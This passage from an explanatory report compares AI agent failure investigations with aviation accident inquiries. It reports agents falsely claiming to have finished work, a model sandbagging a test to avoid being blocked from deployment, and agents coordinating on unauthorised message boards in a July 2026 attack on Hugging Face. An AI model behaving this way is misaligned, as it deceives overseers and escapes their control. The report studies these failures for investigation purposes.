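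Aviation also handles a company's objections differently. Under Annex 13, the investigating authority sends its draft to the states involved and should give the airline and manufacturer a chance to comment, usually within 30 days. The authority must either reflect a state's comments in the report or, if the state wishes, append them. The rules give companies no right to have a finding removed.

METR had asked for more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposed letting outside investigators interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. Over six days at OpenAI in late July and August, Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had also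 closed the model to its own researchers.

In interviews, staff disclosed at least one thing that reflected badly on OpenAI. Several researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. OpenAI let the investigators publish this, although it fell outside the agreed dates. Testimony against an employer's interest usually deserves more weight than testimony that serves it, but an investigator would still look for transcripts from May to check the researchers' account.

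An inquiry can question developers much as it would operators. It should interview them separately, ask each one what they personally saw before asking for the company's explanation, and find out whether a lawyer or manager has reviewed their answers. For a written company account, the investigator needs to know who chose the data, which questions were off limits and who could change the text. If the developer controlled the data, the questions and the text, its explanation of the model's behaviour needs support from evidence the developer did not select.

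## Asking a model why it failed

Investigators can question the model as well as the people who built it. They can question it as often as they like, and it has no licence or job to protect. Its answers can still mislead an inquiry, partly because of how it produces them.

### How a model produces an answer

When the developer asks the coding agent, "Why did you delete the orders table?", the software adds the question to the end of the session's text, followed by a marker that starts the agent's turn. The model then continues the text piece by piece. Once the answer reads "I deleted it because", nearly every likely continuation is a reason. The model can answer without looking up what caused the deletion, and it will usually give a reason even if the text contains none.

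However, the answer may draw on more than the words. For each piece of text, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it can use in later calculations. The activations just before the delete command contained whatever led the agent to write it. Some of that information could reach the answer, even if the agent never wrote it down.

An investigator who reloads the session word for word into the same model reproduces nearly the same activations. Pasting the log into a new chat produces different activations, because the text before the log is different. If a user only writes "yesterday you deleted our orders table", the model has no information from the run and can only guess why an agent might do that.

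### Four kinds of self-account

An inquiry that quotes a model's reasons should record which of these it is quoting.

| Self-account | What the model can draw on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought from before the act | The text and activations up to that point | It may leave out what influenced the act |
| Answer in the same session | The transcript and the activations from the run | The question and any earlier accusations also shape it |
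| Answer in a new session | Whatever the user supplies | It is one reader's interpretation, or a guess |
| Report that the developer trained the model to give | The same as an answer in the same session | The training rewards what a judge accepts as honest |

The model wrote its chain of thought before anyone knew the outcome, so neither hindsight nor an accusation can have influenced it. A remark on a cockpit recording has the same advantage. The chain of thought is often incomplete, though. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that used hints planted in their prompts acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. Even so, a reason that appears in the chain of thought before the deletion is much better evidence than the same reason given afterwards.

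### Can a model observe its own workings?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning a way of knowing them that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour. If models had such access, an investigator could learn something from an agent's answer that isn't in the log.

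Models sometimes describe their own workings wrongly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model said it had added numbers by the method taught in schools, although it had computed the sum another way. The model had probably learned the school method from its training text, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students drew on common theories about what affects people. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, acknowledges such failures but tests whether models can sometimes describe their workings correctly.

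A model's answer to an ordinary "why?" is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got around this with concept injection, which creates the internal state that the model has to report. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

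Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. With the most effective settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

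This is good evidence that an internal state can sometimes affect a model's report about itself. But Opus 4.1 failed in most trials, even though the prompt had told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection. An investigator rarely knows what to tell a model to look for, so the second result may be a better guide to how well a model would do in an inquiry. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how the thought "felt".

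Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking about a mistake. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the bread pattern to its activations before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intentional, and it made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer about whether it meant to say the word depended partly on its earlier internal state. An investigator might therefore get a useful answer about whether a model meant to do something and a made-up explanation of why in the same reply.

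### The case against privileged access

Other researchers have tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they themselves would do in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, although the second had learned from the same examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect of similarity.

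Song and colleagues also challenged a claim that a model could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. Random text looks different from predictable text, so another reader could estimate the setting too. The same objection applies when an agent says it was "rushing", because anyone can see from the log that it skipped three checks.

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models had appeared to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the words of the input predicted the labels about as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without observing their activations.

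They then repeated concept injection with an extra condition. In some trials they injected nothing, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had done well on Lindsey's original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these trials as injections. The models still could not tell these prompts from injections when Singh and colleagues added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer. They may only have detected that something was odd. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

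*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the related argument that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. An investigator would face a similar problem with a pilot who correctly says that something felt wrong but names the wrong instrument.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the other side some support. It traces detection to a circuit in the open model Gemma 3 27B, in which early parts of the network respond to the injection and suppress later parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The model lacked this ability before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Until then, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

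Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the experimenters removed a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is weak evidence that it noticed nothing, because training may have taught it to deny having internal states.

The models in these experiments are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better. But all the injection studies test large, artificial disturbances, so they don't show that an agent can report the ordinary causes of its mistakes. An answer from the original session might contain information missing from the log, but readers can't tell from its wording whether it does.

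### How accurately agents report their failures

Questions about what an agent did ought to be easier, since the transcript contains the answer. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with twelve models by asking agents to review every file in a collection and report how they did it. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

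In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent ended by falsely claiming to have read everything. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and it admitted the gap in only 19.6%. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

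Smyth and colleagues built their five tasks to be long and demanding, so the rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). A report counted even if most of it was accurate.

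Yang and colleagues also studied claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In another 25, the agent presented a cause as established when the evidence didn't isolate it. One agent was trying to find out why an app played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". An investigator reading only that report would not know that the diagnosis had begun as a guess.

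Agents also leave most of their work out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agents reported about one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is sensible, since readers don't need to know about every file search. But the more an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. Human operators make a similar error when they fill a gap in memory with what normally happens.

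### The robots that explained away what they noticed

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with at least one hidden trap. In one, the agent had to put coloured cubes into boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covered one. In another, clear end caps made a phone too long for the box that looked right. When agents failed these two tasks, they claimed success 85% of the time.

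That figure applies only to two tasks in which the failure was hard to see. The agents' reasoning is more informative. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had noted something odd and explained it away. For example, Opus 5.5 noted that the gripper kept stopping early as it lowered a cube. It assumed the cube had reached the floor of the box, let go, and later reported that all the cubes were "resting flat and verified", although two were on the lid. Agents inspected the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false claims.

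An investigator who asked this agent only what went wrong might not hear about the gripper, but could find the observation in the log before the agent's conclusion. The agent misinterpreted that observation, and asking it to be more careful helped little. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal, its success rate rose from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when they told it the hidden cause.

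The agents were also poor at diagnosing failures they knew about. Xie and colleagues told them that an attempt had failed and let them try again. In 51% of the attempts where the GPT and Opus agents missed the real cause, they blamed a slip in the movement and adjusted speed, force or distance. Four models made 36 attempts at the task with the clear lid, and none removed it. A model can repeat a wrong diagnosis many times, so consistency alone does not make its explanation reliable.

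### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a user, a system message asked it for a "confession", a report listing the instructions its answer should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. OpenAI rewarded the confession separately for honesty, and the confession never affected the reward for the answer. This resembles the protection of pilots' safety reports, because an admission carries no penalty.

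In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. Its confession reported that the letter did not meet the requirement. As training continued, the model's answers fooled this judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly 100% of the violations.

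*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can get more reward by confessing honestly, even with a weak judge. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, the model gets more reward by being honest as long as the judge accepts its honest confessions more than half the time. This should often be true, because a model that cheated can point to exactly how it did so.

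OpenAI reports that, in tests meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all trials, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in half of the trials, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't detected. Ambiguous instructions and undetected mistakes are common in accidents, so confessions may be least complete in the cases where investigators need them most.

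The method is also better at revealing what a model did than why. Barak and colleagues tested whether the model would confess to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In many of the cases where it did not confess to this, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. A confession also covers only what someone asks about, while a chain of thought may reveal a problem nobody had considered.

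Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can use the activations from its original answer, which a separate monitor can't. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that training may not reward honesty when people can't spot the problem themselves, because checking a model's claim that "this is fine" can be as hard as checking the original work.

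### Apologies for things that never happened

A model accused of a failure that never happened can accept the accusation and invent a reason for the failure. A post on the blog AI Weirdness describes a new chat that began with a complaint about advice ChatGPT had supposedly given a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had given too much weight to "superficial traits". It also apologised for two other made-up failures, recommending the sale of a cow for three beans and releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park.

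ChatGPT may have been playing along with these absurd complaints, but it also apologised for a plausible mistake it hadn't made, which was telling the user to plant radishes too late. It explained that it had used general timing better suited to tomatoes and beans, and promised to do better. A developer who received that explanation after a real failure would probably find it convincing.

These selected examples don't establish how often models accept false accusations. In Wu's choice-blindness test, most models rarely accepted a false statement about their earlier choice when their reasoning was in context, but some accepted it far more often when the reasoning was absent. ChatGPT had no record of the supposed advice. A complete transcript therefore gives some protection against a misleading question.

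An agent's admission needs checking as much as its denial. Even a model trained to confess can confess falsely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless model and had no planted fault. It still "confessed" to harmful goals, and which goals it named depended largely on the question. For 56 of the 395 claims that Yang and colleagues collected, the agent had conceded that it was wrong, but the records could not establish what had happened.

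In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that pressing a model to admit fault also makes further mistakes more likely, because the model tends to continue in the character the conversation has given it. Goedecke offers no experiment to support this. The recommended alternatives are to correct the model plainly or to return to the point just before the mistake. Returning is also better for an inquiry, because the restored session contains no accusation.

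### How to question a model

Before anyone asks the model why it failed, the investigator saves the state of the run, including the exact text in the model's context, the tool results, the model version, the settings, and the files or database the agent was working on. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. With a saved state, investigators can later test the model's explanation by changing what the explanation cites and rerunning the agent.

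The investigator asks each question in a separate copy of the session, so that no answer affects the next. Each copy starts just after the act, before anyone has complained about it. The agent should have no working tools during questioning, because it might use them to alter the evidence.

The first question should be neutral and not reveal the outcome: "List what you did to the database in this session, and what you saw before each step." The investigator can then ask a separate copy of the model about the reason: "What led to the command at step 46?" The investigator should tell other copies what went wrong only after collecting these answers. A question such as "Why did you panic and ignore the warning?" supplies a motive and a warning, and the model may repeat both.

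Requiring a structured answer can also reduce false claims. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool failure and asked them to respond to the user. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success. Telling the models not to make unsupported claims reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. An investigator can similarly ask a model to list its claims, the transcript step that supports each one, and what the transcript leaves unknown. The tool had failed in every task, so the study can't show whether the structured format would also make models deny real successes.

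Zhu and colleagues found the highest rate of false claims when the user demanded a choice between set answers. With ordinary instructions, the rate was 85% in three of the models. These scenarios also differed from the others in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole increase. It is still safer to avoid questions such as "Was it carelessness or a misunderstanding?" and to accept "the record doesn't show" as an answer.

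Next, the investigator varies the wording and repeats each version, perhaps 20 times. One version should ask about something the agent didn't do, such as "Why did you turn off the backups?" If the copies explain the invented act as readily as the real one, their explanations of the real act deserve little weight. Wording can also affect what models report about their internal states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, hints about what an injected thought might be like led to more false alarms and fewer correct detections.

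Finally, the investigator asks new sessions that did not take the action. Suppose 18 of 20 restored copies say that the agent deleted the table because it looked empty. The investigator then tells 20 new sessions only that an agent deleted a table of customer orders and asks why, and 17 give the same reason. The agreement among the restored copies is then very little evidence for that reason, because the model would guess it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson used the same comparison when they asked students who had not read a passage to predict its effect.

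If the restored copies instead cite an instruction to "keep the database tidy", and the new sessions never mention it, the investigator gives the full transcript to a different model. If that model also cites the instruction, the explanation probably comes from reading the transcript. If only the original model cites it, the explanation might reflect something internal to that model, or just a habit it has. In both cases, the investigator still needs to test whether the instruction contributed to the failure.

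### What carries over from the cognitive interview

Several steps of the cognitive interview work for models with little change. The investigator should ask for a full account before asking about details, use open questions, tell the model not to guess, and keep other people's theories out of the conversation. The investigator can reinstate the context more exactly for a model than for a person, by restoring the original text instead of asking the model to imagine being back at the scene. Asking it to imagine the scene could lead to confabulation, as happened in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* when prompts had the model write a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

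Repeated recall has a different purpose with a model than with a person. An interviewer asks a pilot to tell the story again because the first telling may help the pilot remember something new in the second. A model's second account should come from a separate copy, so that the investigator can see how much the accounts vary. Rapport and silences can help a frightened person search their memory, but there is no reason to expect a pause to help a model. A calm tone is still worthwhile, because everything the investigator writes becomes part of the text from which the model answers.

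## Checking accounts against recorders, logs and replay

Investigators can rarely establish whether an operator's or a model's account is true by asking more questions, so they have to compare it with a record made during the failure. Airliners have carried recorders for decades, and the software around an AI agent can keep a fuller record than a flight recorder does. Investigators may also be able to rerun part of an agent's failure, although the rerun can differ from the original in ways they don't notice.

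### What flight recorders capture

An airliner has two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine speeds and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio calls and background sounds such as warnings, switch clicks and engine noise. It records over its oldest audio, so the start of a long flight may be missing.

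Physical evidence, like a recorder, can be used to check an account. In August 1988 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727, Flight 1141, crashed while taking off near Dallas, killing 14 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit 'Lapses'*, the pilot, co-pilot and flight engineer all said they were sure they had set the wing flaps properly. After the crash, both the flaps and the lever that controls them were fully retracted. A crash can move a lever, so its position alone would be weak evidence, but it matched the position of the flaps.

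The three men had followed the same routine before the same take-off, and each would have expected the flaps to be down. Their accounts may match because of that shared expectation, in which case the three together are little stronger evidence than one.

### Putting an account on a timeline

The two recorders store different things, so investigators first align the recordings using events that appear in both. When a pilot makes a radio call, for example, the voice recorder stores the words and the data recorder stores the press of the transmit button. A few such matches let investigators put speech, warnings and measurements on one timeline. The appendices to the NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Lockheed L-1011-385-1* (1986), a report on an earlier Delta crash, include a plot that combines data from the two recorders.

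The investigator adds the operator's account to the timeline last. Because the account seldom contains clock times, the investigator ties each statement to a recorded event that the operator mentions, such as a call or a warning, and notes the earliest and latest times at which the statement could be true. For example, "I saw the speed drop after the warning" becomes a claim about a few specific seconds, and the investigator can check it against the recorded speed.

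The captain of Flight 1141 told investigators that he had thought he could fly out of trouble, but that he should have applied full power much sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that, according to inquiry documents, he applied it about 22 seconds after he heard an unusual "snap" and nearly 20 seconds after the stall warning system began to activate. These timings support his statement that he was late and show by how much. They don't show when he understood that he needed full power, and he gave his account knowing how the flight had ended.

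### The captain's airspeed on Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese less than two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the crew landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, so investigators could compare the pilots' memories with the cockpit voice and flight data recordings.

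The pilots' accounts matched the recorders on some points. The pilots had noticed the engine noise falling. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes the same change in sound on the voice recorder, and the data recorder showed both engines slowing and the airspeed starting to drop from 219 knots.

The captain's account of his speed did not match the recorded data. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, on a pilots' forum, quotes a passage of the official report about his interviews after the accident. He thought he had reached "green dot" speed immediately after the strike and then maintained it. Green dot is a mark on the Airbus speed display, close to the speed at which the aircraft glides furthest with its flaps up. The recorded speed was below green dot for most of the time after the strike.

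The recorder data show that the captain did not maintain green dot speed, contrary to his statement, but he may well have believed he did. No instrument recorded where he was looking or what he took the reading to be. The NTSB attributed his difficulty in maintaining his intended speed on the final approach to task saturation, meaning that he had more to do in the emergency than he could attend to. This is also a plausible explanation for his mistaken memory, since a pilot who rarely looks at a display has little to remember and may fill the gap with what he intended to do. But that explanation is inferred from his workload, and the recorders provide no direct evidence for it.

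The first officer spent about 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the data recorder showed that combustion had never stopped, which neither pilot could have reported. The engines were too damaged inside to recover, so relighting them could not help. The data alone don't explain why he tried to relight them. No commercially available engine could identify the type of damage for the crew, and the NTSB considered it unreasonable to expect pilots to work it out in an emergency.

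A similar gap existed on the ground between what the radar detected and what the departure controller saw. He had set his display to leave out unidentified objects, which might have been birds, boats or rain. The NTSB judged this appropriate, because showing them all would have kept him from controlling traffic effectively. An investigator who assumed he saw everything the radar detected would judge him unfairly.

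Flight simulators give aviation a limited form of replay. Flight 1549 hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the 3.5 assumed when regulators certified the aircraft for landing on water. From simulations after the accident, the NTSB concluded that an average pilot without engine power would be unlikely to meet all the manufacturer's conditions, so the high descent rate doesn't by itself show poor flying. The simulations tested whether the task was feasible, but they couldn't recreate the captain's surprise or show what he had noticed.

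### What to preserve after an AI failure

An AI agent's record is only as complete as its developer has made it. Some of it disappears quickly, because software deletes temporary files, agents rewrite their own notes and companies replace model versions. The investigator therefore needs to save the following before anyone restarts or repairs the system.

| What to save | Why the investigator needs it |
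|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the service or machine that ran it | The same product name may later refer to different weights, and another service may run the same weights differently |
| Instructions and the full text sent to the model at each step | The agent may have worked from a shortened history |
| Tool calls and tool results, kept apart | The first are what the agent wrote, and the second are what other software returned |
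| Settings, including randomness, random seeds, permissions and time limits | A rerun with other settings tests a different agent |
| Memory files and messages from other agents | These can carry instructions or mistakes from earlier sessions |
| System state: files, databases, running programs and their software versions | The same command can have a different result in a different state |
| The time of each action | Without it, nobody can tell which of two agents acted first |

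The row on tools needs particular care. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's log into a step-by-step report. For each requirement of the task, the report records whether the agent behaved as if it had met the requirement, whether the agent's own text supports this, and whether any tool result supports it. Each "yes" must cite a place in the log. If the coding agent wrote "backup confirmed" before it deleted the orders table, but no tool result mentions a backup, the only support for the backup is the agent's own statement.

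Vineis and colleagues count such a case as consistent because the agent's behaviour fits its own text. They aim to explain the agent's behaviour to users and don't assess whether its final answer was right. An investigator should be stricter and treat "backup confirmed" as part of the agent's self-account, even though it appears in the log beside real evidence.

The log should also be kept in a folder the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could change the log, by accident or on purpose, and the investigator would be checking the agent's account against a record the agent controls.

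### Why reading a log does not establish a cause

Even a complete log doesn't show which step made the run fail. The natural approach is to give the log to a capable reader, often another AI model, and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution and the reader a judge. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on systems in which several agents worked together. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

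Models have improved a lot since then, but testing them requires knowing the right answer, and people who label failures by reading logs can make the same mistakes as the judges. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger set of test cases released in 2026, avoids this problem by creating the failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts one error there and lets the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same data, explains that a case is kept only if the inserted error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. These labels are much better grounded than a reader's opinion, but they are not quite certain, because an agent that behaves somewhat randomly might have failed on a second attempt even without the inserted error.

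*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning that scores are close to the maximum. However, a judge can score highly without working out what went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In one, the agent declared a book ready to put in place, although an earlier step had shown that the book wasn't there. To spot this error properly, a judge has to compare the two steps.

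A simple word-counting program found the faulty step in all 311 runs, although it scored each step by itself and could not compare it with anything. The inserted errors evidently differed in wording from the agent's normal reasoning. An even easier clue was that inserting the error had left no reasoning text after the faulty step in 310 of the runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these cases scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

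Three general-purpose models without this training (GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5) mostly ignored that clue, but they found the faulty step in only 56% to 59% of the runs. Without the agent's reasoning text, they found it in 11% to 15%. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Still, the drop is a good reason to preserve an agent's chain of thought, since failures may be far harder to diagnose from its actions alone.

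Inserted errors may also be a poor guide to real ones. In another set of cases, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a program that used only the words of the current turn. Each was correct on 50.3% of the failures overall. The program did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but far worse on natural failures, which the agents had produced themselves (20.0% against 54.5%). The tasks may explain part of this difference, because most of the natural failures were of one type. An investigator choosing an AI judge should therefore check how it performs on natural failures of the kind under investigation.

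A failure may not have a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that several explanations are often plausible when agents depend on each other, and that much of the models' apparent weakness at attributing failures comes from tests that accept only one answer. If one agent misreads a file and a second fails to check its work, two careful readers could reasonably blame different agents. This is a fair defence of the models, but it also gives an inquiry less reason to accept a model's answer that one agent was to blame.

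Mistakes in a log may also be harmless. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, point out that capable agents often correct their early errors, so the first mistake in a failed run may have nothing to do with the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a November 2026 paper by Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp of Salesforce, cites a study in which failures to check work were common even in successful runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues also found that models tend to confuse symptoms with causes. GPT-5.1 classified the type of failure correctly in only 18.15% of their cases.

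Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how counts can mislead. They examined a published collection of 24,000 runs, some of which exposed agents to harmful instructions. In 84.9% of the attack runs that ended in unsafe actions, the instructions had come in responses from simulated online services. This doesn't show that agents trust services more than local files, because the test builders had put the instructions in service responses in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with services being more dangerous than local files, less dangerous or no different.

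### Four ways to alter an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by running the agent. The investigator restores the system to a moment before the failure, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. Comparing these runs with runs that start from the same moment with the original history shows whether the change matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four types of change, which the coding agent can illustrate.

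The investigator can correct an earlier mistake in the history and replay the run from that point. Suppose the agent wrongly noted at step 20 that the orders table belonged to a test system, and later deleted the table. If it still deletes the table after the investigator corrects the note, the note probably wasn't necessary for the deletion.

A provenance swap keeps the note's wording the same but changes its apparent author, for example to the user or another agent. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving the same false claim between the model's own reasoning and other sources changed the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent may therefore have accepted an error because of where it appeared.

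An investigator can replace the earlier text with harmless text of the same length, called a placebo history, to separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of a long session. The content of the history can have a large effect. In one study of repeated games, replacing most of an 80-round history with invented rounds of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

Finally, the investigator can insert an error, an outdated value or a shortened summary into a history that didn't contain one. If agents with the false note delete the table far more often than agents without it, the note can cause the deletion. Showing that it caused this particular deletion takes more evidence, because something else in the original run might have been enough to cause it.

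All four changes affect what the agent reads. The investigator has to consider separately what the agent has already done to its surroundings. If the mistake at step 20 also led the agent to rename the table, correcting the note leaves a history that no longer fits the database, and the agent may behave strangely because of the mismatch. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to go back to a point before step 20 or correct both the history and the database.

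An agent can badly damage the environment it works in. In one study, agents fixing a series of software bugs fixed 58.9% of them when each bug started from a correctly repaired program, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

These comparisons assume that the restored system is in the same state as it was during the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators measure this and report a replay certificate, which is the rate at which restored runs, with nothing changed, match a reference run under a fixed test. The reference is either the original run continuing live or a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded step.

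To see whether such a check was necessary, they took snapshots of 24 states in simulated tasks from six domains. They replaced the model with a fixed program that always made the correct next move, so the model could not cause any difference. The tools failed at random, as real tools sometimes do, in either 5% or 20% of calls, and the program tried again after each failure. Each restored snapshot was byte-for-byte identical to the saved one, but the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

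The cause was the computer's source of random numbers. A program draws these from a sequence fixed by a starting value called a seed. The live run had already used part of its sequence when the researchers took the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record its position in the sequence. The restored run restarted the sequence, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched.

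Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each snapshot, and the copies agreed with each other for all 24 states even though they had all started from the same wrong position. Agreement among restored copies shows only that the restoration is consistent. To check that it is accurate, an investigator needs to compare the copies with the live or rebuilt run.

In a second simulated environment, restoring a saved database had no effect and produced no error message, because the software was still using an older copy in memory. The researchers found this only because their test compared the restored data with the original. After they fixed it, all 25 restored copies matched.

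The final grade did not change in any of the tests, so the differences may not matter to an inquiry that only asks whether the agent would have completed its task. But the fixed program kept retrying until it succeeded, while a model might respond to an unexpected tool failure by trying something drastic. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such small differences change a model's behaviour. Their experiment is good evidence that snapshots can be incomplete, but it does not show how often this has spoiled a real investigation. They also report that none of the earlier methods they reviewed for rerunning agents, including the one behind *Who&When Pro*, came with a measured certificate.

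How exact a replay must be depends on the claim being tested. To test the claim "In this run, the agent would have stopped at step 46 if the tool had worked", the restored run must follow the original exactly. Testing "From this point, the agent usually deletes the table" requires many runs, but the restored runs only have to behave like live ones on average.

An investigator may be able to test only the second type of claim when a model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to such a service, and none of the four repeats they could compare gave the same answer. All 34 repeats gave the same answer on a server they controlled. Four comparisons on one service is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that a seed doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

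Rerunning an agent to test every explanation would also be expensive, and sometimes impossible, for instance if the agent had emailed real customers who then replied. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a cheaper method, such as an AI judge, if its users had first checked it against reruns of representative cases. An explanation tested neither way may still be worth reporting, but only as a hypothesis from reading the log.

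### Gaps in the record of the Hugging Face attack

The record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face falls far short of these standards, even though the developer cooperated. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked mainly from the agents' transcripts and a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

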